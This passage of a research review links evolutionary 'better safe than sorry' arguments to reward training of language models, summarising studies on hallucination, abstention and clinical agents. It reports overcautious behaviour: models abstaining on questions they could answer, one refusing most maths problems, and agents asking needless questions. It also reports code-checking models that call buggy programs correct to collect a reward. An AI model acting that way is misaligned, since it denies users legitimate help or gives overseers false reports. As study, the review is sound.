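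Once the organism has found an apple, it still has to pick it up, so it must represent where the apple is relative to its body, how large it is for its grip, and how heavy it is for its strength. Nanay calls these action-properties, because an animal can't perform the action without representing them. He argues that representing them reliably is an advantage. He also uses them to answer Stich, who had objected that if someone defends accuracy only about the truths that matter, the easy way to identify those truths is as the ones that help an animal reproduce, which makes the claim circular. Nanay identifies them by their role in guiding movement instead.

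Nanay's claim supports Stich's critics less than it might seem to. The jumpy mouse that runs from the shadow of a plane needs to know where its hole is and how far away, and on Nanay's view it does better if it gets these things right. But it can run without being right about whether the shadow is a cat, so it could represent every action-property perfectly and still have frequent false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that people also misjudge things that matter directly to movement. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, lists several biases in perception that people may well have inherited. A drop looks greater from the top than from the bottom, and an approaching spider appears to move faster than an approaching rubber ball. Both errors are on the safe side. Nanay could reply that what people report seeing doesn't guide their limbs, so someone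 might overestimate a drop and still place her feet correctly. That would save his claim, but conscious judgements of danger could still have the bias that Stich described.

### False beliefs or cautious policies

McKay and Dennett doubt that error management theory requires false beliefs, though it is often taken to be a theory of useful ones. An animal could evolve a policy of the form "when in doubt, do x" without any change in its beliefs. For example, a man who courts a woman on slight evidence of interest may think she is probably not interested but that courting her is worth a try.

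McKay and Dennett also describe people who seem to hold a belief but don't quite. Someone who trembles on the glass floor of the Skywalk above the Grand Canyon is having a bodily false alarm, but she correctly judges that she isn't in danger. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls her state an "alief", an automatic reaction that sets off behaviour without the person's agreement. If some evolved caution is like this, it is neither a false belief nor a sensible policy based on an accurate one.

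Delusions look like a better case of genuine false belief, and some psychologists have suggested that morbid jealousy is an extreme form of useful vigilance. McKay and Dennett doubt that delusions are beliefs, since people who say that an impostor has replaced a relative rarely report the relative missing. They also doubt that delusions do anyone any good. The only false beliefs they accept as useful in themselves are "positive illusions", such as an inflated view of one's own abilities. These have little to do with false alarms, since people who overrate themselves will, if anything, be too bold.

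Haselton and Buss, who were among their critics, replied that a false belief may produce the right behaviour more effectively than a cautious policy does. This is possible, because somebody who is convinced that a food is poisonous won't be tempted by it when she is hungry, whereas somebody who avoids it only as a precaution, thinking it probably safe, might persuade herself to eat some.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) model the distinction mathematically in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. People decide one after another which of two states the world is in, such as whether a dark shape on a forest path is a snake or a stick. Each person gets her own impression and sees what the people before her chose. Biased people see snakes too readily without knowing it. The researchers use the model to examine when this bias will move people's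 beliefs away from the truth.

Let p be the probability that a person currently gives to a snake, and q the reliability she thinks her impressions have, which is more than one half. She expects an impression of a snake with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is the same as

1 − q + p(2q − 1)

Suppose the shape is in fact a stick. Without any bias she would get the impression of a snake with probability 1 − q, and the bias adds an amount α to this. Her belief in the snake rises on average if impressions of snakes come more often than she expects, which happens when α is greater than p(2q − 1), or

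p < α / (2q − 1)

If she thinks her impressions are right 60% of the time, an α of 0.2 is enough to push her belief up, which is the wrong way, from any starting point short of certainty. If she thinks they are right 90% of the time, an α of 0.1 pushes her belief up only when it is below 12.5%. Above that, the evidence still lowers it on average, though the bias keeps it from reaching zero. It would take an α of 0.8 to push her belief up from every starting point short of certainty. A bias in belief therefore does the most damage when people expect their evidence to be poor.

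A difference in how bad the two errors are, by contrast, strongly affects choices whatever people believe. Efferson and colleagues find that behaviour changes most when the errors go from equally bad to slightly unequal. The threshold formula helps explain this. When a miss goes from equally bad to twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%, but when it goes from 19 to 20 times as bad, the threshold hardly changes.

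So a high rate of false alarms is poor evidence of false beliefs, because the harm done by each kind of error could explain it alone. But the model is only used to calculate the consequences of a bias of a given size. It doesn't include competition between biased and unbiased animals, so it doesn't show that selection would remove a biased belief. Fox reports that McKay and Efferson (2010) had earlier suggested, in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, that biases in belief which reduce the overall harm from errors may not exist.

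### Whether the costs stay unequal for long enough

Selection can build a bias into a species only if the same error remains the worse one for a very long time and under varying conditions. Fox doubts that this condition held for many biases about things people can't perceive directly, such as whether a man is honest. He thinks people inherited an ability to adjust how much evidence they demand before believing something, but learn the biases themselves from experience and from their culture.

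Fox admits that this difficulty doesn't affect error management theorists' own examples. He challenges those examples by pointing to differences between people. Haselton and Buss had reported that women underestimate men's willingness to commit, but Fox cites research that found no such bias among women past menopause or women strongly interested in a committed relationship. The older women no longer risk pregnancy, and women who want a lasting relationship have more to lose by turning away a man who intends to stay.

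These findings fit a learned bias well, but they don't rule out an inherited one that depends on a woman's age or circumstances. Fox notes that error management theory allows experience to soften an inherited bias. He also concedes that neither his model nor the older theory has direct evidence from genes or the brain, although he thinks his model explains more cases.

His proposal is awkward for both sides. It replaces Stich's fixed bias with a flexible one, but the bias is still in what people believe. A woman with much to lose doubts that a man is sincere, rather than judging that he probably is and acting cautiously anyway. If beliefs come in degrees, this looks like a mistake, because how bad an error would be has no bearing on how likely the man is to stay. If belief is all or nothing, she has to decide how much evidence is enough, and it is reasonable to demand more when a mistake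 would be worse.

Stich's argument is stronger if beliefs are all-or-nothing. An animal that can only classify food as "poisonous" or "safe" can't represent a 10% probability of poison, so it can only be cautious by classifying doubtful food as poisonous. It could avoid this by believing that the food *might* be poisonous, as McKay and Dennett's pedestrian does about the car. But that requires a more complicated mind, which takes more resources to build and run.

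### The price of keeping beliefs and thresholds apart

The best answer available to Stich's side is that accurate judgement combined with a cautious rule takes more resources. An animal that estimates the danger, keeps a separate record of how much harm each error does and then compares the two needs more memory than one that simply runs from rustles, and it takes longer to react. Haselton and Buss's reply also depends on which approach takes more resources, and McKay and Dennett, in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, grant that this question is open. They think nobody can say whether a mind needs fewer resources to mislead itself or to inform itself accurately and adjust its policies until someone works out what the actual mechanisms require.

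The example of the strong and weak cues shows what such a calculation would involve. In the open, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to run on either cue, so a crude animal that always does this loses nothing. Beside the burrow, where a miss is 4 times as bad, the weak cue's 10.6% chance of danger is below the 20% threshold for running. The best policy there is to run only on the strong cue, which gives an average loss of 0.178 of a false alarm per case, against 0.31 for running on either. The flexible animal therefore saves 0.132 of a false alarm per case, but only beside the burrow.

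If the animal spends half its time there, flexibility saves the equivalent of 0.066 of a false alarm per case, or 6.6 calories at Nesse's figure of 100 calories per flight. If it spends a fiftieth of its time there, the saving is about a quarter of a calorie. The crude rule is the better design whenever the extra machinery needed for flexibility uses more calories than flexibility saves.

With ten cues and one decision, a crude animal needs ten links from cue to response, while an accurate animal needs ten probabilities and a threshold. With eight decisions that each weigh the errors differently, the crude animal needs 80 links, while the accurate one needs ten probabilities and eight thresholds. This comparison is rough, because a link only has to store a yes or a no and a probability needs finer detail, but a single set of accurate estimates still takes less storage once enough decisions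 use it.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny describes the evolution of belief in similar terms. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) summarises his view that the simplest control systems are "detection systems", which connect a cue in the environment directly to a response. States more like beliefs evolved from these, and they can lead to a wider range of behaviour.

Sterelny's distinction creates a difficulty for Stich. Stich's argument works best for an animal that uses its information for only one thing, such as running when it hears a rustle, but such an animal may have no beliefs to be false. Once a state guides enough different behaviour to count clearly as a belief, exaggeration starts to harm some of the decisions that depend on it. Stich needs intermediate cases, where an animal has real beliefs about a danger but uses them for very little apart from avoiding it. Beliefs about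 poisonous food might qualify, if the animal only ever eats a food or leaves it.

Speed may matter more than memory. A mouse that stops to estimate the chance that a shadow is a cat may be caught before it can act. McKay and Dennett note that quick and frugal systems make many errors, and that an animal with enough resources benefits from a further system that checks the results and discards the bad ones. A mouse built like this would jump at the shadow, look again and go back to feeding. It would raise as many false alarms as a mouse without the second system, but each would waste less time, and the false belief would last only until it looked again.

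A crude, biased rule is therefore justified when few decisions depend on the judgement, the relative harm of false alarms and misses seldom changes, the time or machinery saved outweighs the harm from needless alarms, and the rest of the system cannot learn to discount the exaggeration. If the relative harm changes often, or many decisions use the same judgement, an accurate estimate with an adjustable threshold will usually do better.

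## The view that reward training makes models too bold

Stich and his critics both start from cases where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. But many of the rewards that developers use on language models favor boldness, because a right answer or a finished task earns a point and a confident mistake loses no more than "I don't know". Those who think reward training makes models too bold argue that training on such rewards removes caution, so models guess when they should abstain and act when they should check.

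### Why guessing beats abstaining

A student whose exam has no penalty for wrong answers should never leave a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models are in the same position. Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A model with a chance p of being right earns p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0.

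Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The example doesn't prove that scoring caused the guesses. The researchers also argue that a model trained only to predict text, without rewards, will produce some falsehoods.

When a model abstains from a question it would have got right, it raises a false alarm and loses the 1 point it would have earned. A wrong answer is a miss, but it scores the same as abstaining. The ratio of the miss penalty to the false-alarm penalty is therefore zero, so the model maximises its score by abstaining only when it is certain to be wrong.

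The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen chance t, a designer sets

c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

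Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state t, how confident a model must be to answer, in the instructions for each question. Without it, a model can't determine the required confidence, and the best model under one penalty for wrong answers may not be the best under another.

Their proposal concerns tests and bears on training only indirectly. They found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined marked every answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores on those tests have a reason to train models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. But developers can also train on rewards that differ from the tests, and the 2025 paper cites evidence that training on human preferences has reduced some falsehoods,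 such as conspiracy theories.

### Abstention before and after training on maths problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how a reward for right answers alone affects abstention. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They instructed the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and any other reply earned 0.

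They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. They made some of these by having another model, o3-mini, alter ordinary problems, for example by deleting a fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Deleting the words "starting with 1" makes the problem unsolvable, but a model that had been through reward training assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

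Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The abstention rate fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, to 2% or less in nine of the twelve cases.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training problems, all of which had answers. The models may have lost the habit of abstaining because the reward gave no credit for it, or because no training problem called for it.

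As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The same Qwen model then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on ordinary school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. With half the training problems unanswerable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on answerable maths fell from 36% to 25%. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, and needed a larger share before it learned to abstain.

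On factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located, the Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 9% to 99%. This doesn't show that the model could tell an unanswerable factual question from an ordinary one, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths problems. A model that refused every factual question would have abstained on 100% of these.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards abstention on unanswerable questions, and adds a reward if the model correctly explains what is missing. That may make blanket refusal less rewarding, because a model can't correctly explain what is missing from an answerable question.

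### Scoring abstention separately

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on questions that had answers the models didn't know, and compared two scoring rules. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, and gives one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the first rule, GRPO gives the right answer a signal of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38, so it discourages abstentions as much as mistakes. Under the second rule, the signals are +2.12 for the right answer, −0.71 for each mistake and +0.71 for each abstention. If the model instead gives five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions on an easier question, the second rule gives each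 abstention −0.71. The second rule therefore encourages abstention where the model is mostly wrong and discourages it where the model is mostly right.

Wei and colleagues also tried scores of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a test of factual questions, when the model could read retrieved documents. Some of the percentages are calculated from the others. The second column shows the chance of being right above which a model scores higher, on average, by answering than by abstaining.

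| Training | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Reward, abstention scores −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward, abstention scores −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Reward, abstention scores 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Reward, abstention scores +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

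The models abstained more when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the incentive argument predicts. But the table is also evidence against the claim that only reward training makes models bold. Supervised fine-tuning removed abstention completely because every training example contained an answer.

In the same study, preference-based reward training raised Llama's abstention rate on CRAG from about 15% to 28% when the model had no retrieved documents, but made almost no difference when it had them.

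Wei and colleagues call the abstention in the last row excessive. Compared with the row above, the model abstained on 9.7 more questions per hundred, giving 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones. The extra abstentions are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. A user who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure treats a wrong answer as three times as bad as a right one is good, so this user should prefer the model in the last row.

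Some abstention is hard to justify, however heavily wrong answers are weighted against abstentions. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the example answer becomes "I don't know" whenever the original model fails a question in all of 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, a model abstained on 91.3% of school maths problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83% right before the training. The model trained with a score of 0 for abstaining abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

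Other researchers vary the same scores to suit the task. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and adjusts the score for abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adjusts the penalty for wrong answers instead, and suggests 1 for help with homework and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure.

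### When a penalty makes a model stop answering

A heavy penalty for wrong answers may not teach a model to abstain selectively, as the formula recommends. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of every 100 questions and a 40% chance on the other 40. Its best policy is to answer the 60 and abstain on the rest, which earns an average of 0.36 points per question. At the start of training it answers everything and loses an average of 0.20. If training makes it equally less willing to answer every question, its average score rises steadily towards zero, and a developer who watches only the score will see improvement until the model has stopped answering.

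Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how a model can get stuck there. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let m be the average score when it does. The pressure that training puts on the decision to answer is proportional to

a(1 − a)m

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that seldom answers rarely learns that answering would have been rewarded. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model pulls the model back toward answering, but Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it fades at the same rate.

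They list three conditions for the collapse. Answering everything must lose points on average, the model must have the option to abstain during training, and the decision to answer must depend on a limited internal signal that all questions share. Without the third condition, training could make the model less ready to answer hard questions while leaving its readiness to answer easy ones unchanged.

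In one set of experiments, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model, trained once, eventually began to answer again. This is clear evidence that a penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain too often by the reward's own standard, because answering the questions it could solve would have scored higher.

Reward training doesn't always make models too bold. Without retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model was right on only 40% of CRAG questions, too few to make answering everything worthwhile when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. After training, it abstained on 45% of the questions but still answered 39% correctly. The proofs also don't fully cover ordinary language models, because Che and colleagues' result for whole written answers assumes that a model uses separate parameters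 for answering and refusing.

Standard GRPO can push a model towards too much abstention and, later in the same training run, towards too little. Once the model has almost stopped answering, a group of eight attempts will contain at most one answer. That answer receives +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong answer is. A penalty of 3 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50% instead of 75%.

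Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence r between 0 and 1. It earns points for being right, plus a separate score for the report,

1 − (Y − r)²

where Y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it earns most on average by reporting 0.7. Developers then choose a threshold when they deploy the model, and discard answers whose reported confidence is too low. In the experiments this raised the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the quality of the confidence reports together. It also gives a model the combination that Stich's critics recommend, an accurate estimate with a separate rule for acting on it.

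### Clinical agents that choose how many questions to ask

Abstention is only one kind of alarm. An agent that looks things up before it acts can also check too much or too little.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, to handle simulated patients. In one task, the agent reviews a request for a repeat prescription. It can ask about twelve findings, such as declining kidney function or dehydration, and then has to approve, change, deny or escalate the request. The simulator scores the decision against the patient's true severity of illness, using a table the researchers wrote. The agent's value on a case is that score minus 0.03 for each question, so a decision that scores 0.90 after three questions has a value of 0.81.

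The researchers first trained the agent with supervised learning on example conversations that showed careful questioning. They then trained it with GRPO, using this value as the reward. The table gives the averages on 60 new cases, seven of them high-risk.

| Agent | Questions per case | Value, all cases | Value, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.2 | +0.386 | +0.151 |
| After supervised warm-up | 2.8 | +0.318 | +0.195 |
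| After reward training on outcomes | 1.3 | +0.431 | +0.032 |
| After reward training with credit for questions | 1.6 | +0.415 | +0.043 |

The warm-up made the agent better on dangerous cases but worse overall. Murphy and Saenz attribute the overall loss mainly to the agent investigating harmless cases too much. Reward training then cut the agent's questioning by more than half. Overall value ended up higher than before the warm-up, but value on high-risk cases ended up lower.

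This fits the view that reward training removes caution, but the penalty for asking questions explains only part of the change. The warm-up added 0.6 questions per case, which lowered value by 0.018, but overall value fell by 0.068, so the agent must also have made worse final decisions on average. Outcome training then raised value by 0.113. Asking fewer questions accounted for 0.045 of that gain, and the rest came from better decisions on the cases that weren't high-risk, where the average value rose from about 0.33 to 0.48.

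The bolder agent was an improvement by the researchers' own table of scores. That result would reverse only if a hospital gave each high-risk case about seven times the weight of any other case. Many hospitals might, since the researchers chose the scores for the experiment and no clinical experts have validated them. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one training run per method and only seven high-risk patients.

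Murphy and Saenz's proposed remedy is to reward useful questions directly. When an outcome is the only thing that earns a score, every step in a successful conversation receives the same encouragement, including steps that contributed nothing. The researchers therefore added a term to the training reward:

value + λ × reduction in uncertainty

They measured uncertainty about the patient's condition by its entropy, which is highest when every condition is equally likely and zero when one condition is certain. An agent earns extra credit for reducing this entropy, and λ sets how much credit a given reduction earns. Repeating a question doesn't reduce the entropy, so it earns no credit. All the reported values exclude the extra credit, so collecting it can't by itself improve an agent's reported results.

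The credit gave the repeat-prescription agent little benefit. Early in training, the value on high-risk cases was still +0.205 with the credit, while outcome training had already lowered it to −0.007, but this advantage disappeared as training continued.

The credit worked better when the agent had to investigate chest or abdominal pain. Over three training runs, the average value was +0.313 with the credit and +0.285 without it. Murphy and Saenz also counted how often at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible result. For patients at moderate risk, this share rose from 38% to 67% with the credit. The agents still asked only 2.1 questions on average, compared with 3.9 for the ideal policy. The test also included just two high-risk patients.

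In a third task, the agent chose a dose of a blood-thinning drug. The researchers varied λ and left the rest of the training unchanged.

| λ | Questions per case | Value, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 2.76 | −0.022 |
| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The ideal policy asks 2.77 questions on average. A useful question typically reduces uncertainty by about 0.33, so when λ, the weight on reducing uncertainty, is 0.1, the agent gets a reward of about 0.033, just over the 0.03 penalty for asking. At 0.2 the reward is more than twice the penalty, and the agent learned to ask for information that wasn't worth having. Judged by the task's own penalties, reward training made this agent over-cautious because the developers had set the reward for caution too high. The settings with the fewest questions gave the highest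 overall values here, but Murphy and Saenz warn that those agents did so by treating aggressively on little information.

### From missed bugs to false reports

The clearest reversal comes from models that check code. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave two small models short programs, half of which had a bug. A model could answer "correct", which always earned a reward of b, or answer "buggy" and supply an input meant to make the program fail. The second option earned r if the input exposed a bug and nothing otherwise.

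This imitates a common problem in rewarding code review. Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so training that relies on tests also rewards a model for answering "correct" on any buggy program that passes them.

Before training, a share s of a model's bug reports on buggy programs included a working example, so a bug report on a buggy program would earn s·r on average. When s·r was too low relative to b, the models learned to call at least four in five buggy programs correct. When s·r was twice b, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times b, they called about half of all correct programs buggy.

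The incentive can explain some of these false reports. If a model estimates a chance d that a program contains a bug, reporting one earns d·s·r on average, which is more than the guaranteed reward b when d is above b/(s·r). If s·r is three times b, reporting a bug has the higher expected reward whenever d is above one in three. Bottman and Oblomkov give a different explanation. They calculate that updates that make a model more likely to report bugs in buggy programs also make it more likely to report them in correct ones, even though a report on a correct program earns no reward. If they are right, some of the false alarms come from how the model learns and would appear even where the reward gives no incentive for them.

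## Whether the evolutionary argument applies to training on reward

Philosophers have already applied the literature on evolution and true belief to language models, but to answer a different question, whether such models have beliefs at all. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. They are replying to some critics who had argued that a language model only predicts which words are likely to come next, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to truth. An investor who cares only about profit will make more of it if she is right about which firms will do well, and a model might likewise predict text better if it keeps track of which statements are true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that humans come from a process that favours reproduction,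 and they still track the truth in some domains.

Levinstein and Herrmann, citing Stich, accept that some settings put little pressure on beliefs to be accurate. They distinguish between settings where a creature has beliefs but gains nothing from true ones and settings where it gains nothing by forming beliefs at all. For the second kind, they cite models, including one by Stephens, of when an animal should learn from its surroundings and when it should behave the same way everywhere. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is therefore "largely an empirical matter".

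The question is also hard to investigate. Researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. The probes were right about 82% of the time on statements of scientific fact, but only about 40% of the time when the statements contained a "not".

None of this predicts that models will be over-cautious. The argument is also mainly about training on text, where nobody decides that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. One has to compare reward training directly with natural selection to see whether the better-safe-than-sorry argument applies to reward training.

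### The same equation with a different quantity in it

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation. If wᵢ is the share of a population that belongs to type i, fᵢ is that type's growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate, then

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Types that grow faster than average become more common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same equation for a simple form of reward training, where wᵢ is the probability that a model follows policy i, and the policy's average reward replaces the type's growth rate. The match is exact for natural gradient ascent. Ordinary gradient training follows a distorted version of the equation, but it also ends up with the policies that have the highest average reward.

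In the earlier example with a strong and a weak cue, raising the alarm on either cue is less accurate than raising it on the strong cue alone, but it loses 0.46 per case instead of 0.778. If a model starts with an even chance of following each policy, then under the equation the odds in favour of the less accurate policy double about every 2.2 units of training time. The equation doesn't include accuracy, so the policy's lower accuracy doesn't slow the doubling.

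*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) reports a similar match for whole networks. Evolving a network's weights by very small random mutations is equivalent to noisy gradient descent on the same objective. But a real network doesn't keep its policies separate. In Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding models, training that encouraged correct bug reports may also have encouraged false ones.

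These results suggest that the better-safe-than-sorry argument can apply to training, because evolution and training both favour whatever scores best. But they don't show whether a cautious policy does score best, and the answer may differ between our ancestors' environment and a training run.

### Who decides how bad a miss is

A mouse that overlooks an owl loses its future offspring. This penalty can't be set wrongly, because natural selection works through the number of offspring animals leave. In training, designers choose the penalty for each error, and they can choose badly. Misses are much worse than false alarms for many natural dangers, but this is true of a reward only if someone designed it that way. Under the right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer, so the same argument predicts boldness rather than caution.

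Evolved caution can also be wrong for an animal's current circumstances. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to 1,595 additional road deaths. But selection could respond only to things that actually reduced survival or reproduction in the ancestral environment, whereas a reward can attach the wrong penalty to an error from the start of training.

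Selection doesn't always favour the safer option. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, simulated populations in which cautious individuals always received a payoff of 10 and gamblers received 5 or 15 with equal probability. When individuals made one choice in their lives and had offspring in proportion to their payoff, the cautious type took over in 53 to 56% of simulations. With ten choices per life, its advantage was too small to detect. When only the most successful 10% could reproduce, gamblers had the advantage, because nearly all of that 10% were gamblers who had received 15.

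Some training may resemble this last case. Developers who generate many answers and train only on the highest-scoring tenth would favour answers that occasionally score very well over ones that reliably score fairly well. This extrapolates from Kolodny and Stern's model, which doesn't include AI training.

### What a fatal mistake costs

The threshold formula works even when a miss is fatal, with the lost offspring as the harm of the miss. Death is a finite loss for a lineage, since relatives may carry the same genes, and an animal that avoided every risk of death would starve. A model that misses a danger in training only loses some points and goes on to the next prompt, but a designer can set the penalties for misses and false alarms in the same ratio as the animal's losses. Selection therefore need not produce far more caution than training.

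A penalty may leave out future losses. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but on every trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so a robot trained on single trips learns to go through the crowd.

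If the robot keeps taking the direct route through the crowd, someone will almost certainly destroy it eventually. Over n trips, the direct route earns an average total of 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) points, and the safe route earns 80n. The direct route's average is higher only for the first 22 trips. A robot that maximises average reward will therefore learn to avoid the crowd if each training run is long enough to include the deliveries it would miss after being destroyed.

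Developers often score a language model on one answer or one task at a time. If a mistake causes later harm, such as losing a user's data or making the user less willing to ask again, that harm affects training only if the designer includes it in the score. This is a reason to expect reward training to produce too little caution, but it depends on how long the runs are and which penalties the designer chooses.

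### When good and bad years multiply

Luck also affects selection and standard reinforcement learning differently. Suppose type A doubles in number every year. Type B multiplies by 3.6 in good years and by 0.6 in bad ones, and each year is equally likely to be good or bad for the whole type. B's average yearly multiplier is (3.6 + 0.6)/2 = 2.1, higher than A's 2. Starting from one unit of each type, the possible results after two years are as follows.

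| Years | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 4 | 12.96 |
| Good, bad | 4 | 2.16 |
| Bad, good | 4 | 2.16 |
| Bad, bad | 4 | 0.36 |
| Average | 4 | 4.41 |

B has the higher average but is ahead in only one case out of four. Its long-run growth factor is the square root of 3.6 × 0.6, or about 1.47 a year. After 20 years, half of them good, A has grown about a million-fold and B only about 2,200-fold. B needs at least 14 good years out of 20 to be ahead, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Selection will almost certainly favour A in the long run, whereas a learning program rewarded with the average number of descendants would choose B.

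Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, showed this happening in a trained program. The program started with 100 units of wealth and decided before each of 1,000 coin tosses what fraction to bet. Heads added 50% of the stake and tails took away 40%. They trained the program with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and its median final wealth over 100 runs after training was 0.00025. When they rewarded changes in the logarithm of wealth instead, the median was 5,645.

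The first program succeeded at its task. Its average wealth over a million runs was about 48,000, because a few runs ended enormously rich. It bet boldly because it was rewarded for average wealth, and in this game betting everything maximises that average. Betting a quarter maximises long-run growth. When the researchers changed the reward, the same training method produced a much more careful program.

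This difference matters less for false alarms than it first appears. In the example with types A and B, all members of a type have good and bad years at the same time. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* shows that if each individual's luck is independent instead, good and bad results even out across the population and selection favours the type with the higher average, which is B in this example.

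McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, calculate how much extra weight selection gives to shared dangers. If a disaster kills a proportion p of all carriers of a gene, selection treats those deaths as worse than the same number of separate deaths by a factor of

α = −ln(1 − p)/p

Shared risk multiplies the weight of a miss by about 1.5 when a disaster kills 60% of the carriers, and by only 1.05 when it kills 10%. Suppose an animal has to judge whether a storm is coming, a missed storm kills 60% of the carriers, and the average harm of a miss is 19 times that of a false alarm. The shared risk then lowers the best threshold for responding from a 5% chance of a storm to a little over 3%. A cat usually catches mice one at a time, and a poisonous mushroom may be eaten by a single animal, so these threats get almost no extra weight. The usual examples of the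 better-safe-than-sorry argument are of this kind and don't depend on multiplicative growth.

Most errors by language models are also separate. One user gets a needless warning, another gets bad advice, and training adds up the scores for the two responses. The exception would be a mistake that every copy of a widely used model makes at the same time. Unlike training on average reward, selection would make a lineage especially wary of such a mistake.

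### Mice and a learning program in the same arena

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared an evolved animal with a reward-trained program on nearly the same task. The researchers put eight thirsty mice in a hexagonal arena with obstacles and water. A robot chased each mouse when the mouse was in view and searched hidden parts of the arena when it wasn't. If the robot got within about 27 centimetres of a mouse, it caught the mouse and blew a puff of air at it.

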